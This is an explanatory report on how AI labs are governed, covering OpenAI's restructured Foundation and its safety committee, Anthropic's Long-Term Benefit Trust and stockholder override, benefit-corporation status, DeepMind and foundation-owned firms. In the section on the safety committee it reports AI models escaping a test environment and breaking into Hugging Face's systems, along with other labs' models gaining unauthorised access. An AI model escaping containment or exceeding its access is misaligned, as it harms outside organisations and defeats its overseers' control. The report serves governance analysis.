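| The promise to stop competing with and assist a safer rival stays | Yes, among the company's published principles but not in its certificate |

Not For Private Gain called the eventual restructuring a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charity's purpose. The original plan would have removed almost all oversight of the business by the attorneys general.

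The largest loss was probably the profit caps. Obsolete uses an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the charity most of it. The figure is highly speculative, but OpenAI had designed the caps for the case in which it built AGI. If OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company instead, the charity may well be better off with its 26% stake.

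### Who can enforce the mission

The attorneys general can now enforce both the duties of the Foundation's directors and the 20 commitments. They can enforce the duties if, for example, the directors keep someone on OpenAI Group's board who undermines the mission, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A missed report, which would breach the commitments, is much easier to prove than a director's disloyalty. Not For Private Gain thinks oversight could be more active than before 2025 because OpenAI must now meet regularly with both attorneys general's offices.

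The Foundation can in principle enforce the mission too, since its stake is large enough for it to sue OpenAI Group's directors. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing themselves.

Members of the public have no such right, and Musk's case shows how hard it is for anyone else. Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning towards profit, and he asked the court, among other things, to block the restructuring. According to Obsolete, the judge had indicated she could block it if Musk had the right to sue. In May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, found Musk had brought the claims too late, and the judge agreed. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity.

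That leaves two elected officials, and Obsolete doubts that they can withstand a company as powerful as OpenAI. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance the mission. OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman said after the approval that he had promised Bonta not to make that threat. Still, the same two officials had made OpenAI abandon its first plan, and the company made significant concessions to get their consent to the second.

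### The boards in the first year

The Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the open letters, thought this overlap seriously weakened the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Todor Markov, also a former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission made up for some of the weakness, because the attorneys general could enforce it.

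Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal to the company first, their power over appointments mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid from Musk. Such rights can therefore help managers keep their jobs as well as help a charity defend its mission.

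In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. He is the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and his appointment met the attorneys general's deadline about seven weeks early.

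The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website whose publishers had lobbied Bonta in May over the boards' overlap, calls this the bare minimum. It counts two Foundation-only directors out of 11. They cannot outvote the others, but they can see the same information and raise objections. The choice of Christiano also meets one of Not For Private Gain's requests, for a director who knows enough about safety to judge the company's decisions.

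Musk's lawsuit also made directors' business interests public. The *Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. By its account, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras deal, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

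These holdings weaken the defenders' argument, which depends on directors having no reason to prefer the company's growth to the mission, though none of this proves that a director steered a contract for private gain. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most of the board is independent under a narrow definition. Not For Private Gain applies a broader test that counts business ties to OpenAI and its industry, and under that test most directors have a possible conflict.

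The *Report Card* is less convincing when it accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring. The charity's certificate, as amended in April 2020, already gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the Foundation's website uses the same words today. The word "safe" appeared in the old for-profit company's operating agreement, in the phrase "safe artificial general intelligence is developed". OpenAI Group's certificate uses the charity's wording but adds the rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, which probably matters more than the omission of "safe".

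### The safety committee and the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that nonprofit control still has an effect is the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. He said in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before a final review had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

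In an ordinary company, no committee with a duty only to the mission could have delayed these models. But the testimony doesn't date the delays, and the committee has existed since 2024, so some or all of them may have come before the restructuring. OpenAI has not named the models or explained the committee's concerns. There is also no public sign that the committee has ever stopped the company when it wanted to go ahead. Easy cooperation could mean that OpenAI takes the committee seriously, or that the committee has asked for little.

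A harder test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. California's attorney general opened an inquiry. The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI to halt the tests until it could show that it could control them (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the charity, were not among them.

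Not For Private Gain concluded from OpenAI's own disclosures that the company could have foreseen and avoided the incident, because staff had noticed related problems weeks earlier and let testing continue. The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. In August, the company announced new safeguards and slowed its training while it put them in place.

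Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the charity's control is unlikely to have caused the incident, but it did not prevent it. The models involved were in internal testing, and it is unclear whether the committee has any authority at that stage. If it does not, the Foundation has no veto over one of the most dangerous stages of development.

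The committee may also lack the staff to use its power. Its members are part-time directors, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked for them full time. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Taylor testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is accurate about who does safety research, but it leaves out the safety oversight role that the attorneys general fought to keep at the Foundation.

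### A very rich charity

The Foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other charity in the United States. The figure comes from a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion was equity in OpenAI Group and the rest was rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.02% of its assets.

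That comparison is a little unfair because the charity began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and received its new stake two months before the year ended. Spending has since risen. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. Even so, a private foundation of this size would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the rule does not apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity.

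Defenders of nonprofit control worry less about the grants than about how the shares might affect the Foundation's judgement. The charity now has a great deal to lose if it delays a profitable model. Its warrant for extra shares, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, gives it another reason to prefer speed. Not For Private Gain warns that these incentives could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The old structure also promised the charity money if OpenAI did extremely well, but the charity's directors then had to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision.

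A stock market listing would add many more shareholders with an interest in growth. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 without settling on a date. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. OpenAI had not published that report by September 2026.

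## The case for other designs: trusts, benefit corporations and foundation-owned companies

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. An independent trust chose most of its directors when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, three years after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" at such a company when profit and mission conflict.

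Anthropic's trust is one of several alternatives to OpenAI's design. Elon Musk's xAI for a time had only benefit-corporation status, DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate independence from Google, and European foundations have long owned large companies. These designs differ in who chooses the directors, what duty the directors owe, who can enforce that duty and who can override the people in charge.

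### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic is a PBC whose stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status lets directors weigh that benefit against profit but does not make them answer to the public for how they do it. Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for this reason, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond itself, and wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit and public benefit well in those cases.

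The Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. The company picked the first five, and the trustees have since chosen new members for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which earns nothing but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. As Fried and Reiter describe it, the Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three as Anthropic raised more money. It now has four of the seven seats. The trustees have filled those seats with people other than themselves, whereas OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members.

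The OpenAI Foundation's directors may consider only the mission. Anthropic's trustees have a looser duty, because the Trust's purposes match the three interests that a public benefit corporation must balance, including stockholders' returns. The trustees could consistently put either safety or profit first. Anthropic's directors also have no clause like the one that requires OpenAI Group's directors to ignore profit in safety decisions.

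The trustees' other powers are modest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the listing prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot halt a model's release as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company must tell the Trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their chosen directors to stop the step. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. However, Fried and Reiter, who read the company's charter from early 2026, found little beyond vetoes that protect the Trust's own right to elect directors.

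Because the Trust is not a charity, no attorney general supervises it for the public. Its terms let groups of stockholders enforce it if they have held a large enough stake for long enough, so the people who can sue are mostly those with a financial reason to want the trustees to do less.

### The stockholders' override

A supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who advised on the Trust called this provision a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required majority grows over time because they expected commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful.

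Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch" and see a trade-off in it. Investors have less to fear from trustees they can remove, but trustees who know they can be removed may hesitate to act when the mission needs them to. Fried and Reiter doubt investors would use the override if humanity were really at risk, since few would want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect investors to use it mainly against directors who behave unreasonably.

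This is reassuring only if everyone can see the danger. Suppose the trustees think a model is dangerous, but the investors think it is safe and very profitable. The investors would consider the trustees unreasonable, and the override would work against the mission in the kind of dispute the Trust exists to settle. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the AI Lab Watch project, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

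Outsiders had trouble judging this because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the majority required for an override when loops examined the structure in early October 2026. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no override provision, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, creates a single Class F share for a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute it, and it lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), whereas the Trust's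 share has no end date.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, whose holders can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to weaken the founders' influence over the override, because it would shrink the founders' stakes, then just under 2% each.

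If Mowshowitz is right, people whom the trustees are supposed to oversee can now overrule them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before they could defeat their board, but Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trustees with a vote. The filing defends the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their financial interest in growth. The arrangement protects the mission well against outside investors, but much less well against a mistake by the founders.

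The Trust has not always used the power it has. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not filled the seat. They therefore had three directors on a board of six, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The other five directors were:

- Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board;
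- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix;
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis;
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official;
- Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The sources disagree about who elected Liddell and Daniela Amodei. Fried and Reiter list Amodei as the Trust's choice and Liddell as the common stockholders', while loops lists the reverse.

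The Trust also had an empty seat in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The other three were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

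### Benefit-corporation status alone

Without a trust or a charity above them, a PBC's directors depend on shareholders for their seats. PBC status does let them delay a product or spend money on tests for the sake of safety, and a shareholder who sues over lost profit will probably lose.

The same freedom lets directors do very little for anything besides profit. Fried and Reiter point out that, because the statute sets no weights, directors could weight profit, the people affected and the public benefit equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. By the same logic, other directors could give profit nearly all the weight. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, whom Fried and Reiter quote, wrote in 2022 that thousands of cases guide the directors of ordinary companies but none deals specifically with PBCs.

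Only larger shareholders can challenge a board decision in court, since the public benefit purpose gives directors no legal duty to members of the public. If a PBC's charter limits damages, as OpenAI Group's does, directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay even if they lost, so a shareholder has little to gain from suing.

Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. In August 2025, CNBC reported that the company had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general for a year to loosen its charity's control, but xAI needed no such permission. Its change attracted little notice for more than a year. The status had required so little that dropping it may not have made xAI any less safe.

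### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, possibly the kind that nonprofit groups use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind remained its subsidiary. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research team.

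DeepMind's founders asked for control after they had sold the company. Google could choose the lab's directors and overrule them, and it had never promised independence, so outsiders had no promise to enforce. OpenAI began as a charity, so anyone who wanted to invest had to accept the charity's control. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that OpenAI's origin as a charity under state supervision is largely why its restructuring kept directors whom investors could not replace. A founder who wants this kind of control is much more likely to get it before taking investors' money.

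### Companies held for income and companies held for a mission

Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex all belong to or answer to enterprise foundations, which permanently control a business. Many of these companies have done well, but Eldar and Orberg (2025) show in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* why their success is misleading evidence that a charity can run an AI lab.

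A nonprofit may own a company for income. The company tries to make as much money as its competitors, and the nonprofit spends its share of the profits on charity. Companies with strong brands or patented medicines suit this purpose because they earn steadily even in a recession, when donations and other investments tend to fall.

A nonprofit may instead hold a company so that the business itself serves the mission. Eldar and Orberg's examples include firms that employ people who struggle to find work, firms that buy from poor farmers, and OpenAI. Such a nonprofit needs to take little cash out of the company. Its job is to stop investors from changing the company's purpose and to make sure managers follow it.

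The Novo Nordisk Foundation belongs to the income group. It appoints a majority of Novo Nordisk's directors. Its objectives are to give the company a stable basis and to fund research, hospital work and other good causes. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation's control alone achieves the first objective, because it keeps hostile bidders and activist investors away. The other objectives require money, so the foundation and the outside investors both want the company to be profitable.

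A charitable trust that supports a school has about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and appoints every director. The trustees must keep the school funded, and would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit to other goals. Hershey is also an ordinary corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first.

These companies show that a charity can be a patient and competent owner. But OpenAI's mission may require its nonprofit to make the company turn down profits. The charities that own these other companies have good reason not to ask for that, so their example doesn't show that a charity can do it.

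OpenAI has become more of a hybrid since Eldar and Orberg wrote, because the Foundation now has a 26% stake to pay for its grants. They describe the clothing company Patagonia as a similar hybrid. One nonprofit receives Patagonia's profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a separate trust holds the votes and keeps the business to environmental standards. Patagonia split these roles for tax reasons, but the split would also help an AI lab. At OpenAI, the board that would have to delay a profitable model also decides how to spend the charity's money. If separate bodies had those jobs, the one in charge of safety could delay a model without reducing its own budget.

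Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has no conflict with outside investors because its foundation owns the whole business. Fried and Reiter also place Patagonia and the German engineering company Bosch among firms that have a mission-driven controller and no outside investors. This structure is hard to copy in AI, where a single lab may raise more than $100 billion. It also does not remove every outside pressure, since most of Mozilla's revenue has long come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

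### Independence from investors

Eldar and Orberg would let charities hold companies for income fairly freely, but would set stricter rules for companies meant to serve a mission. American law now does almost the reverse. It generally stops private foundations from keeping more than 20% of a business by taxing the excess at up to 200%, yet it lets other charities control companies with few safeguards against investors' influence. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the 20% limit because it counts as a public charity. If it lost that classification, its 26% stake would appear to exceed the limit.

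Their main proposal is that the controlling nonprofit should be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company. They consider this more important than independence from founders or donors, which existing rules tend to focus on. Anthropic's trustees already meet this test, although the override limits how they can use their independence.

The proposal would have helped OpenAI's board only a little in November 2023, because the pressure came from staff and Microsoft, not from investors on the board. A rule about investors would also miss some of the current directors' business ties to OpenAI. To be useful at an AI lab, the rule would have to cover suppliers and customers too.

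### The designs compared, and the case for regulation

| Design | Who chooses the directors | Duty | Who can enforce it | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation | Mission only on safety and security; PBC balance otherwise | Attorneys general, for the Foundation's duties; large shareholders, for the company's | Other shareholders can remove up to a third of directors a year but cannot replace them |
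| Anthropic | The Trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | PBC balance | Large shareholders | A supermajority of stockholders under the 2023 terms; founders and employees together since the listing, according to Mowshowitz |
| PBC alone | Shareholders | PBC balance | Large shareholders | Shareholders, who can replace directors or drop the status |
| DeepMind | Google | No independent duty to a mission | Google | Google |
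| Novo Nordisk and Hershey | A foundation or trust chooses most or all of them | The company's interests at Novo Nordisk; stockholders first at Hershey | Shareholders, for the company's duties; public authorities, for the foundation's or trust's | Nobody outside, while the foundation or trust keeps its votes |
| Mozilla | The Mozilla Foundation | To serve the foundation's mission | Attorney general, for the foundation's duties | No outside investors |

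OpenAI is the only AI lab whose controller has a duty to the public that an official can enforce. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman, do not think even that is enough. They had served on OpenAI's board, which had the strongest formal powers of any in the industry, and had seen how little those powers achieved. In an article for *The Economist* in May 2024, they argued that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate the industry.

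Competition strengthens Fried and Reiter's argument. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. The company had previously paused work on models it classified as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. A law could remove that excuse by holding all the labs to the same rule.

But Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, and that people inside a company might protect the public in the meantime. Insiders see new models before regulators do and can act on a risk that no statute mentions. At OpenAI, they have already asked for delays.
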